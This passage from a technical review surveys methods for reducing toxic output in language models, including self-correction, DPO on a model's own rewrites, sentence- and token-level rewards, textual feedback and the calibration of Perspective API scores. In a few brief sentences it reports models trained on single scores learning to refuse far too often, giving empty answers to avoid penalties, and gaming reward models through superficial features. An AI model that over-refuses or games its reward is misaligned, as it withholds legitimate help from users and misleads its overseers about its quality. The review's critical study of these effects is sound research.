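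Ganguli and colleagues found this ability only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. They attribute it to large models learning to follow instructions and learning what people mean by words such as "bias". The instruction could also make a model overcorrect. When asked whether to admit a student to a law class, the largest model favored white students by 3% without the instruction, but favored Black students by 7% with the instruction and the reasoning step. The size threshold now looks too high, since *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) found the ability in a model with 3.8 billion parameters that had received safety training.

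Guangliang Liu of Michigan State University (not the Liu behind DExperts) has led several studies of what happens inside smaller models. In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) had Mistral 7B correct its continuations of RealToxicityPrompts over ten rounds. Its toxicity scores fell, but the model tended to keep the toxic phrase and add harmless sentences after it. In one example, a news item reported that a footballer called the opposing team "a bunch of cowards". Two rounds later, the text still contained the phrase, followed by sentences criticizing the remark. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 87% of 300 sampled cases. In the rest, the model mostly wrote nothing meaningful or never changed its answer.

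Adding text like this may lower the score of the whole passage without removing the insult. In the football example, though, the insult is a quotation, and deleting it would make the news item less informative.

Liu and colleagues also measured how closely the model's hidden states matched a direction associated with toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 2. In the later layers, the values ranged only from about 1.03 at worst to 0.98 at best. They concluded that self-correction is "superficial". The small difference is hard to interpret because nobody knows how far hidden states have to move before a model writes something different.

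A follow-up paper, *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), found that detoxification levelled off after about six rounds in Zephyr 7B, a model based on Mistral. When the researchers inserted immoral instructions at rounds 2, 5 and 8, the hidden states immediately moved towards toxicity, despite the earlier instructions to avoid it. This suggests that the model was responding mainly to its latest instruction.

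In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) showed models two of their own answers from different rounds of revision and asked which was less toxic. Mistral 7B chose correctly less often than it succeeded in making its answers less toxic. This is evidence that the model is better at reducing toxicity than at recognizing it, but the comparison is not quite fair. A revision counted as successful if the last answer was less toxic than the first, while the two answers shown to the model came from randomly chosen rounds and could be almost equally toxic.

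The same study compared sources of feedback. After five rounds, Mistral's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.053 to 0.043 with a general instruction, and to 0.022 with written comments from a DeepSeek chat model. As in CRITIC, outside feedback helped more than the model's own judgement, though here it came from a language model instead of a toxicity classifier. Liu and colleagues argue that Mistral made poor use of the comments, because removing them hardly changed its hidden states. But the toxicity score with comments was about half the score with the general instruction, which is better evidence that the comments were useful.

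Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* that models could identify the stereotype in at most 67% of the cases of stereotyping they had corrected successfully. Guessing would have been right about half the time, since the question had a yes-or-no answer. The researchers then trained a small Llama model on texts that described a situation, gave a biased answer and named the stereotype.

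| Stereotype | Correction before | Correction after | Diagnosis before | Diagnosis after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.891 | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.668 |
| Age | 0.841 | 0.649 | 0.611 | 0.687 |
| Nationality | 0.907 | 0.930 | 0.633 | 0.603 |

Each time one ability improved, the other got worse. If correction depended on recognizing the stereotype, they should have improved together.

Toxicity is usually easier to spot than a stereotype, and some small models detect it well. Zhang, Jiang and Zou asked models to label 10,000 statements from ToxiGen. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct missed none of the toxic statements and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. The base version wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless ones.

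This accuracy may not carry over to other kinds of text. On ToxiGen, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct had an AUROC of 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a set of real tweets containing implied hate speech, its AUROC was 0.689.

### Training a model on its own revisions

Zhang, Jiang and Zou used this ability to build Self-Reflective Detoxification, a framework they published in January 2026. The model finds and rewrites its own toxic passages, then trains on the results. No person or outside classifier labels the data.

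The model first writes responses to 8,000 ToxiGen prompts and lists the expressions in them that it labels as toxic. The most frequent ones, usually 50 words, form its "signal list". Llama 3.1 8B's top five were "lazy", "stupid", "threat", "hate" and "terrible". Qwen2.5 7B's included "not", which can appear in insulting phrases but is also one of the most common words in English.

The model then writes continuations of a new set of prompts, and the software checks each new word against the list. If the word is on it, the model classifies the text so far as toxic or not toxic. If it classifies the text as toxic, it rewrites the text and continues from the new version. The list saves time because the model doesn't have to judge the text after every word, but a toxic passage that contains none of the listed words goes unchecked.

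Each toxic text and its rewrite become a training pair for DPO. If y⁺ is the rewrite, y⁻ the toxic original, p the model in training and p₀ the model before training, DPO minimizes

L = −log σ( β × [ log(p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original. The bracket is then log 4, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

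Zhang, Jiang and Zou compared the method with DPO on two existing collections of rewrites: ParaDetox, written by crowdworkers, and DetoxLLM, made with ChatGPT. The table shows the fraction of outputs that Perspective scored as toxic on 4,000 ToxiGen prompts.

| Model | No extra training | ParaDetox | DetoxLLM | Own revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
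| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

The models' accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed the same or improved. Perplexity more than doubled for Llama 3.1 and Qwen, but from very low starting values.

The comparison favors the models' own revisions in two ways. The revisions came from ToxiGen prompts, as did the test prompts, while the other collections came from elsewhere. For three of the four models, the researchers also used a learning rate ten times as high for the revisions as for ParaDetox (the learning rate sets the size of each training update). On prompts taken from ParaDetox, Llama 3.2 3B's toxic fraction fell only from 9.16% to 7.30% after training on its ToxiGen revisions. The large gains in the table therefore may not carry over fully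 to other kinds of prompts.

Perspective classified at most 0.02% of the rewrites as toxic, even with 20,000 prompts. A simpler method, in which the model reasoned about how to respond safely before rewriting, left between 0.07% and 1.25% toxic on a smaller set. The word-by-word checking was slightly better, but plain prompting already achieved most of the reduction in toxicity.

Many of the rewrites probably changed the meaning. The model's instructions include a sample correction that changes a complaint that students are lazy into a suggestion that they may benefit from more motivation and support. Rewrites of ToxiGen texts scored 0.79 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.93 for ParaDetox, though they were more fluent. The researchers chose to rewrite whole sentences so that the wording would be natural.

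### Prompted and trained correction compared

The published results for CRITIC and the trained corrector of Welleck and colleagues look similar:

| Method | Generator | Toxicity probability before | Toxicity probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained corrector | GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 0.026 |
| Trained corrector | GPT-3 Instruct | 0.275 | 0.023 |
| CRITIC | Text-Davinci-003 | 0.210 | 0.045 |
| CRITIC | ChatGPT | 0.192 | 0.040 |

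The two middle rows are the most comparable, because both generators are instruction-following versions of GPT-3 or its successor. The trained corrector does better in this comparison, but the result isn't conclusive. Gou and colleagues used 1,000 prompts and collected their scores in 2023, after the earlier study. CRITIC also stops revising once a text scores below 0.1, so it doesn't try to reduce toxicity as far as possible.

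Azmat et al. and Campbell et al. compared prompted and trained correctors on the same generators and found little difference. But they tested answers to harmful requests rather than toxic continuations.

Prompting requires no training, but it takes more computation per continuation than a trained corrector. CRITIC needs up to four rewrites by a large model and up to four queries to Perspective for each continuation. The trained corrector can also need several rounds, but it has only 774 million parameters. Self-Reflective Detoxification does the extra computation up front, and after training the model writes at its normal speed. Llama 3.1 8B took 6.5 hours to process 3,000 prompts, so 20,000 would take about 43 hours at that rate.

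More rounds of prompting don't always improve a text. In *AEGIS* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), small models rewrote existing posts with the help of a detector that marked the toxic words. When the models could also criticize and revise their rewrites, toxicity fell from 0.35 to 0.25. One measure of similarity to the original fell from 0.90 to 0.88, while a language model acting as judge rated the meaning as slightly better preserved. In one example, a Chinese sentence calling disabled people a burden on society became one calling them a part of society, which is harmless but no longer expresses the writer's opinion.

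The methods also differ in when they need a toxicity classifier. CRITIC needs one for every text it corrects. The published version uses Perspective, so it will stop working when Perspective closes unless developers substitute another classifier. Scoring every text also allows the software to withhold any that still score badly after the last round. The trained corrector needs a classifier only during training, and afterwards it does not flag texts that would still score badly. Krishna's method and Self-Reflective Detoxification need one only to measure the results.

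Without a classifier, successful revision depends on how well the model judges its own text. The evidence on this ability comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters and from OpenAI models of 2023, and the strongest models of late 2026 may judge much better. A fair test would give a prompted model and a trained corrector the same drafts from a current generator. People, or a classifier that neither method had used, would then grade the results.

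## One toxicity score compared with more detailed feedback

Most of the methods described so far learn from one toxicity score per text. A continuation might score 0.85 because of a single swear word or because every sentence is hostile, and a model trained on the score alone has to learn the difference by trial and error. More detailed feedback can name the kind of toxicity, show where it occurs or describe the problem in words. Researchers have tried each of these on RealToxicityPrompts and found lower toxicity scores every time, but not every experiment shows that the extra detail caused the improvement.

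### Naming the kind of toxicity

The corrector that Welleck and colleagues trained normally receives only the prompt and the draft. In another experiment, they also gave it a short instruction such as "decrease toxicity in profanity". The instruction names one of Perspective's attributes, but the method for choosing that attribute differs between training and use.

During training, the software has both the draft and the target text that the corrector should produce, and it names the attribute whose score falls the most between them. In use, there is no target text, so the software sends the draft to Perspective and names the attribute with the highest score. If a draft scores 0.8 for insult and 0.7 for profanity, and its target scores 0.5 and 0.1, the software would name profanity during training, because that score falls by 0.6, but insult in use. The feedback can still help the corrector,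 because it has learned to reduce whichever attribute the instruction names.

| Version | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, uncorrected | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 |
| Corrector without instructions | 0.171 | 0.026 | 11.81 |
| Corrector with attribute instructions | 0.156 | 0.020 | 11.86 |

With the instructions, about 200 of the 10,000 test prompts produced a toxic continuation, compared with about 260 without them. For two independent samples of 10,000 prompts, the standard error of that difference is

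√(0.026 × 0.974 / 10,000 + 0.020 × 0.980 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0021

The difference of 0.006 is 2.8 standard errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.002 to 0.010. Both versions used the same prompts, which normally makes the standard error smaller than this. The table doesn't include the spread for expected maximum toxicity, but scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.171 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.38. Even with a standard deviation that large, the difference of 0.015 would be nearly three standard errors.

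The improvement is therefore probably not due to chance in which prompts and continuations were tested. But this calculation leaves out differences between training runs. Two correctors trained identically except for the random order of their examples might also differ by a few thousandths, and the table has only one figure for each version.

A bigger problem is that only the version with instructions queries Perspective during correction. It does so before each correction, so the test could require up to 750,000 queries (10,000 prompts, 25 continuations and three corrections). Perspective was also used to score the results. A corrector without instructions could have used the same queries differently, for example to keep the lowest-scoring version among the draft and its three corrections. The lowest of four scores cannot exceed the last version's score, so this would have lowered toxicity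 or left it unchanged without any information about attributes. The gain may come from the extra access to the classifier, from the attribute names or from both.

The same paper's sentence-writing task, CommonGen, avoids this problem. Its feedback listed the required words missing from the draft, which the corrector could have worked out from the prompt and the draft. The share of required words in the corrector's sentences still rose from 94.58% to 95.88%, which suggests that pointing out a problem can help a little by itself. On arithmetic problems, feedback raised the success rate from 74.31% to 81.76%, but that feedback came from a language model that had seen the correct solution. Welleck and colleagues treat that result only as a sign that written feedback is feasible.

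### Separate directions for separate kinds of toxicity

In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) tested toxicity attributes by steering GPT-2 Large as it generated text. They trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden states to find a direction associated with toxic comments, then subtracted part of that direction at each token. One version used a single direction for all toxicity. Another had separate directions for obscenity, insults, identity attacks, threats and other toxic comments, and subtracted whichever was closest to the current hidden state.

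The researchers grouped the hardest RealToxicityPrompts by their highest-scoring attribute and averaged the toxicity scores of one continuation per prompt. The right-hand column shows how many comments of each kind were in the data they used to find the directions.

| Type of prompt | No steering | One direction | Separate directions | Comments in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 | 8,449 |
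| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 | 7,877 |
| Identity attack | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 | 1,405 |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 | 478 |

Using a separate direction for each kind of toxicity helped most with identity attacks and threats. Both are rare in the data, so a single direction learned from all toxic comments mostly reflects insults and obscenity. This is a good reason to separate kinds of toxicity in training, since an average score can hide poor results on the rarer and sometimes more serious kinds.

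With directions for only the four named categories, the average toxicity score over all prompts was 0.274, worse than the 0.224 for a single direction. Many comments that people had marked as toxic fit none of the four categories, and adding a direction for these lowered the score to 0.140. The full method reached 0.089, but it also adjusted the steering strength at every token, so that figure does not isolate the effect of the categories.

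The categories also overlap. The directions for insults and obscenity had a cosine similarity of 0.76, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When Cho and colleagues added a penalty to push the directions apart, the similarity between obscenity and threats fell from 0.18 to 0.01, but the similarity between insults and obscenity only fell to 0.71. Insults and obscenity go together in ordinary use because people often insult each other by swearing.

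### Rewarding each sentence separately

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, studied where in a text the reward arrives. They trained GPT-2 Large with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, in two ways. If T is the toxicity score and y₁ … yₘ are the sentences of a continuation, the whole-text reward is

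R = 1 − T(y₁ … yₘ)

The sentence-level reward is the amount by which each new sentence lowers the score of the text so far:

rⱼ = T(y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) − T(y₁ … yⱼ)

When these rewards are added together, every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel:

r₁ + … + rₘ = T(empty text) − T(y₁ … yₘ) = R − (1 − T(empty text))

Suppose the toxicity score is 0 for the empty text, 0.05 after one sentence, 0.70 after two and 0.60 after three. The sentence-level rewards are −0.05, −0.65 and +0.10, which add up to −0.60. The whole-text reward is 0.40, which is exactly 1 more, and this difference is the same for every continuation.

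The ideal model reweights continuations by exp(reward / β), and a constant like this disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Both kinds of reward therefore have the same ideal model. If one works better in practice, it must be because training with it gets closer to that ideal.

The sentence-level reward makes it easier to find the cause of a bad score. In the example, the penalty of −0.65 arrives at the end of the sentence that contains the insult. A whole-text reward arrives only at the last token, so PPO's second network has to learn to predict from the insult that the final reward will be low. PPO also usually gives less weight to rewards that arrive long after a token. If the weight shrinks by 5% per token, an unexpected reward 40 tokens later counts about 13% as much as an immediate one.

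| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| PPO, whole-text reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| PPO, sentence-level reward | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity was 38% lower with the sentence-level reward than with the whole-text reward, and perplexity stayed close to the original model's. These figures are averages over three training runs. They are not comparable with the corrector's because Wu and colleagues took the highest toxicity score from four continuations of up to 48 tokens, while the corrector's tests used 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Unmodified GPT-2 Large scores 0.192 in Wu and colleagues' tests and 0.527 in the corrector's.

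This is the cleanest of the experiments on RealToxicityPrompts, since the total reward is the same apart from a constant and neither model uses Perspective after training. However, the sentence-level version needs more queries during training, one per sentence instead of one per text. It also learned faster, so longer training with the whole-text reward might have narrowed the gap. The second network was a smaller version of GPT-2 because of limited memory. This may have disadvantaged the whole-text reward, which depends more on that network's predictions.

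Sentence-level rewards share a weakness with the toxicity score they come from, which can fall when harmless text is added around an insult. In the example, the third sentence receives +0.10 because it lowers the score of the whole passage, although the insult is still there. Liu and colleagues similarly saw Mistral 7B correct itself by adding harmless sentences after a toxic phrase. Basing the reward on each sentence's own toxicity score would avoid rewarding this kind of dilution, but it could miss insults that depend on the sentence before.

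### Rewarding single tokens

Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, made the reward more detailed still by using a reward model that writes text instead of giving a score. They trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, teaching it to write the better answer when given the worse one and to copy the better answer when given that. Aligner, the corrector from the same research group, was trained in much the same way.

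The software rewards an answer by comparing it with what the reward model would generate. Each token before the first difference gets +1. From there on, a token gets −1 if the reward model would have generated a different token and 0 if it would have generated the same one. For example, suppose the answer is "She is a complete idiot" and the reward model would generate "She is a bit stubborn". If each word is one token and the reward model would not have generated "idiot" after "complete" either, the words get +1, +1, +1, −1 and −1.

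Zhou and colleagues either gave each of these rewards to its own token or added them up and gave the total at the end. Comparing the two methods shows the effect of where the rewards are placed. Comparing the total with an ordinary reward model's score shows the effect of training the reward model on text. They tested the methods on questions about safety, and GPT-4 judged how often the trained model's answer was safer than the original model's. Another model scored helpfulness, with higher scores being better.

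| Reward | Safety win rate, 2B model | Safety win rate, 7B model | Helpfulness, 2B model | Helpfulness, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.45 | −2.65 |
| Ordinary score, given at the end | 0.59 | 0.60 | −9.57 | −12.23 |
| Token rewards, added up | 0.71 | 0.64 | −9.16 | −8.22 |
| Token rewards, given separately | 0.88 | 0.81 | −4.14 | −4.03 |

Placement improved safety more than changing the reward model did. It raised the win rate by 0.17 on both models, while changing the reward model raised it by 0.12 on the smaller one and 0.04 on the larger. Placement also prevented most of the loss of helpfulness. With the ordinary score, the models learned to refuse far too often.

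It is unclear how precise these results are. Zhou and colleagues print a spread beside each trained model's win rate, such as 0.88 ± 0.11, but the spreads match p(1 − p), the variance of a single yes-or-no result with probability p, so they do not show how much the win rate itself might vary.

Rewards for single tokens can also go wrong in ways that a score for the whole text might not. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the negative rewards, the models learned to give empty answers, since these contain no token to penalize. The 2B model did this in 68.5% of cases and the 7B model in 86%.

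Feedback on smaller units of text is not always better. In *Text2Grad* (2025), which tested rewards on summaries, marking phrases worked substantially better than rewarding every token, and the token labels took six to eight times as much text to write. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), a reward model that scored single tokens sometimes gave a high reward to only a few letters of a word. It also kept rewarding a sentence that the language model had already repeated, while a reward model that scored longer segments gave the repetitions consistently low scores.

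People also have difficulty judging very small units of text. In a separate question-answering experiment, Wu and colleagues asked workers to mark errors in answers. The workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained a factual error.

### Replacing labels with words

Quark puts a special label in front of each prompt to mark the continuation's toxicity band. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) replaced these labels with the phrases "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic". Their method, ALT, otherwise works in much the same way. After training, every prompt carries the phrase "nontoxic".

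| Method | When Perspective scored it | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | early 2022 | 0.218 | 0.044 |
| Quark | early 2022 | 0.196 | 0.035 |
| Quark, same model tested again | late 2023 | 0.148 | 0.018 |
| ALT | late 2023 | 0.082 | 0.004 |

Abadal Lloret and colleagues report that ALT reduced toxicity by 62% compared with PPO. That comparison uses scores from two versions of Perspective. The same Quark model scored about a quarter lower in 2023 than in 2022, so a good part of ALT's advantage over PPO may come from the change in Perspective. ALT's score is about 45% lower than the retested Quark's.

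Even the 45% does not isolate the effect of wording, because ALT was both trained and evaluated on scores from the 2023 version of Perspective, while Quark was trained on scores from the 2022 version. A fair comparison would retrain Quark on the newer scores.

This experiment does not test richer feedback. The software converts the score to a band and the band to a phrase, so the phrase cannot contain any information about the continuation that the score lacks. For example, it does not distinguish a threat from a swear word. If the phrases do work better, the likely reason is that GPT-2 has already learned roughly what "toxic" and "nontoxic" mean, whereas it has to learn a new label from scratch.

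Abadal Lloret and colleagues made two fairer comparisons on other tasks. For summarization, they trained their own version of Quark with the same reward model as ALT. The average rewards were close, at 3.52 for Quark and 3.58 for ALT. But when GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with those of a PPO model, it preferred ALT's 50% of the time and Quark's only 36% of the time.

A dialogue experiment compared feedback written as phrases, such as "harmless and very helpful", with numbers for the same categories, such as "harmful:0,helpful:2". The phrases worked better. With the numbers, the model became less harmful partly by giving less helpful answers, such as declining to answer or changing the subject. GPT-3.5 both supplied the feedback and judged the answers, so the grading was not independent.

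Free-form comments did worse. For summarization, Abadal Lloret and colleagues had GPT-3.5 comment on each summary in its own words. After six rounds of training, the model's summaries were no better than before, as judged by GPT-4, which chose them over the earlier ones 51% of the time. The comments were more detailed, but GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary. It was more consistent when choosing feedback from a fixed list.

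### Free-form feedback with newer models

Free-form feedback has worked better in more recent experiments. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, trained models on their own answers together with written criticism. The ideal result is

p(y | x, c) ∝ p₀(y | x) × P(c | x, y)

Here p₀ is the original model and P(c | x, y) is the probability that answer y to question x would receive criticism c. To get a good answer, the user sets c to the kind of praise a good answer would receive. GeDi uses Bayes' rule in the same way, but with a toxic or non-toxic label instead of a whole sentence of feedback.

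Luo and colleagues argue that a single score discards useful information. A correct but repetitive answer and a concise one full of typos might both get 0.8, although they need different corrections. In their experiments, training on written criticism matched or beat strong score-based methods, but they did not test toxicity.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used written feedback to train the reward model instead. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert and graded short stories by Qwen3-8B, writing detailed comments before giving each score. A second copy of Qwen3-8B then learned to grade in the expert's place.

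When the second copy learned only from the expert's scores, training against it began to make the stories worse, in the expert's view, within 200 steps. When it learned from the full written gradings, it stayed reliable for much longer. With about the same amount of data, the stories then improved as much as they did when the expert graded every one directly. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. The model that wrote the stories still received a single number as its reward, so the written gradings helped by making the second copy a better judge.

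Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for safety in *RUBAS*. They trained AI agents with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no checks on the agent's choice of tools, the information it passed to them, the safety of its answer and its helpfulness. They compared this with a single safe-or-unsafe verdict from another model. The table shows the average risk in four safety tests, where lower is safer.

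| Model | No further training | Single verdict | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% | 26.0% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8% | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1% | training failed | 28.2% |

The rubric did clearly better than the single verdict on Qwen3-8B but only slightly better on Qwen3-14B. On both models, the two methods left the agents about equally good at using tools. The comparison does not isolate the effect of detail, because GPT-5.1 wrote a new rubric for each task. A rubric could list the tools the agent had to call or avoid, and the model that gave the single verdict did not have this information.

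The software combined all the checks into one number before training, as in Ye and Benton's experiment. Detailed judgment can therefore help a model even if the model receives only that number.

### The case for a single score

A single score is simple to use and compare. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that reward models for whole responses are easier to train and evaluate than those for single tokens, and that labels for single tokens are scarce. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), another survey, calls single-number rewards the most extensively studied way to train on feedback. Researchers who use a single score also know in advance what they are trying to improve, and can't choose afterward the attribute on which their method does best.

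With a single score, users also don't have to choose how much weight to give each attribute. Suppose one text scores 0.7 for threat and 0.1 for profanity, and another scores 0.1 for threat and 0.9 for profanity. If both attributes count equally, the second text is worse, with a total of 1.0 against 0.8. If threats count three times as much, the first is worse, with 2.2 against 1.2. Perspective's overall score still depends on such a choice, which Jigsaw made indirectly by deciding which comments to collect and what to ask the people who labelled them.

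How a rubric's parts are weighted may matter less than which parts it includes. Loye and colleagues compared fixed weights with weights that a language model chose for each task, and safety differed by at most 3.0 percentage points. Leaving out a whole part of the rubric had larger effects. Removing the checks on the agent's final answer lowered the safety score by 12.0 points. Removing the checks on the information passed to tools raised safety by 6.2 points but lowered the tool-use score by 3.8. In Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment, separate rewards for relevance, accuracy and completeness competed with each other.

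Recent work on toxicity still often uses a simple reward. *Text Detoxification* combines its two rewards into one number, with an adjustable weighting, and gives every token in the rewritten text the same credit. *AlphaAlign* (2025), a safety training method, mainly checks whether the model refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, with an additional reward for helpful answers. It leaves the model to work out its own reasoning.

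The usual objection to a single score is that models learn to exploit it. *RubricBench* (2026) argues that an opaque score encourages models to raise it through superficial features such as length or tone, and that a list of specific checks leaves less room for this. The difference between the two kinds of reward model in Ye and Benton's experiment is consistent with that argument, though the experiment concerned stories, not toxicity.

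Perspective's attributes are a weak basis for more detailed feedback because their boundaries are unclear. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw does not explain how the attributes differ or whether they cover every kind of toxicity. Both problems seem to matter in practice, since Cho and colleagues found that two of their four named categories overlapped heavily and that the four together missed much of what people called toxic. If a swear word raises the insult and profanity scores almost equally, small errors can decide which of the two the corrector is told to reduce. Telling the corrector which words caused the high score might be more useful.

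### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would train several copies of the same corrector on the same drafts and change only the feedback. All the copies would query the classifier equally often and stop correcting after the same number of rounds, so better access to the classifier could not explain any difference between them.

| Feedback to the corrector | Purpose |
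|---|---|
| None | starting point for the comparison |
| The toxicity score, as a number | effect of knowing how toxic the draft is |
| A randomly chosen attribute | effect of receiving any instruction at all |
| The highest-scoring attribute | effect of knowing the kind of toxicity |
| The most toxic sentence, marked in the draft | effect of knowing the place |
| A written comment based on the same scores | effect of putting it into words |

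The random attribute is the most important control because, if it helped as much as the correct one, the improvement that Welleck and colleagues found would have little to do with the kind of toxicity. To test wording separately, researchers could train ALT with its usual phrases, with new labels, and with the usual phrases assigned to the wrong bands. If the phrases' meaning matters, the correctly assigned phrases should work best and the misassigned ones worst.

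The test would need about 9,800 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in toxicity probability from 0.026 to 0.020 at the usual 5% significance level. The standard set of 10,000 is therefore only just large enough, although comparing results prompt by prompt would reduce the number needed. Each version would also need several training runs.

People could not rate 25 continuations of every prompt, but they could rate a smaller sample from harder prompts. If 20% of the texts from one version were toxic and 15% from another, about 900 ratings per version would give the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. The raters should also check how much of the original meaning each correction preserves.

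## How toxicity classifiers assign scores and where they err

A toxicity classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, so its errors depend largely on which texts the labellers saw and what instructions they followed. Perspective's errors are unusually well documented, partly because Jigsaw published much of its training data and its own tests for bias.

### From people's labels to a score

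Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, used interviews, documentation and published code to reconstruct how Jigsaw built the service. Jigsaw paid online workers to rate comments, including some from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. At least ten people rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. Jigsaw then merged their ratings into a single label. The workers also marked whether the comment contained features such as insults, threats or profanity, which gave Jigsaw the labels for the separate attributes.

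Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, but the workers' instructions counted a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". A friendly "don't be daft" might count as toxic under the instructions but not under the definition. Hartmann and colleagues object that the model therefore learned something different from what its users thought it measured.

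The original model turned each word into a list of numbers and passed these to a neural network. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the multilingual model that Jigsaw introduced later. It reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and learns how to group them into pieces of words. This makes it less sensitive to misspellings and emoji than a model with a fixed vocabulary. A final layer turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

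Jigsaw first trained this model to fill in missing stretches of text, half of them from web pages and half from a collection of 4.6 billion messages and comments. It then trained the model to predict toxicity using 38 million labelled records, most of them in English.

Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say is missing from Jigsaw's documentation. The limit doesn't affect a 20-token continuation, but a 150-word response, the length Kini and colleagues tested, has roughly 900 characters. If researchers submitted it whole, a threat in the last third would not have affected the score.

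### What a score of 0.7 means

Jigsaw's last step was to adjust the raw scores with isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the share of similar-scoring texts that people labelled toxic, while never giving a higher raw score a lower final one. Suppose people labelled as toxic 10% of the texts with raw scores near 0.2, 40% of those near 0.4, 30% of those near 0.6 and 80% of those near 0.8. The share falls between the two middle groups, so the method merges them and gives both their combined share, which is 0.35 if the groups are equally large.

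Gehman and colleagues read the score as a probability because of this adjustment, but Hartmann and colleagues disagree, since half of the data Jigsaw used for it was toxic.

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, used tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British election to test whether toxicity scores can be read as probabilities. They drew 50 tweets from each of 20 equal score ranges, 1,000 in all, and had five trained annotators label them using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. If the scores were probabilities, about 500 of the tweets should have been toxic, but the annotators each flagged between 12 and 103. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to only a 20% chance that most of the annotators would call the tweet toxic.

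The half-toxic data set could account for this gap by itself if about 10% of the tweets sent to candidates were toxic. A score of 0.7 would then mean about a 21% chance that a tweet was toxic. But the annotators had spent at least six weeks labelling hateful content on other projects, so ordinary rudeness may have seemed mild to them. The study can't separate these two explanations.

Perspective was much better at ranking the tweets. Its AUROC was 0.899, so a toxic tweet would score higher than a non-toxic one about 90% of the time. Vidgen and colleagues tested the scores as probabilities using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for toxic, 0 for not). Perspective's Brier score was 0.25, no better than answering 0.5 for every tweet. After the researchers refitted the scores to 80% of the labelled tweets, the Brier score on the rest fell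 to 0.06.

Researchers can use toxicity scores to compare methods for reducing toxic continuations, but the share of texts they report as toxic depends heavily on the threshold. The usual threshold of 0.5 is lower than the one Jigsaw recommended, which was 0.8 according to Vidgen and colleagues and 0.7 according to a later study of German tweets.

### Agreement with people on ordinary text

Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgement before relying on it. Three of them rated 100 documents from OpenWebText and 100 texts generated by GPT-2.

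| Texts | Agreement with Perspective | Correlation with Perspective's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 web documents | 88% | 0.83 |
| 100 texts by GPT-2 | 80% | 0.65 |

With samples this small, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 82% to 94% for the documents and 72% to 88% for GPT-2's texts, so the difference could be due to chance. The lower correlation suggests that Perspective is less reliable on machine-written text, which most of the research uses it to score. The raters were three of the people who designed the test, and other readers might have agreed with Perspective more or less often.

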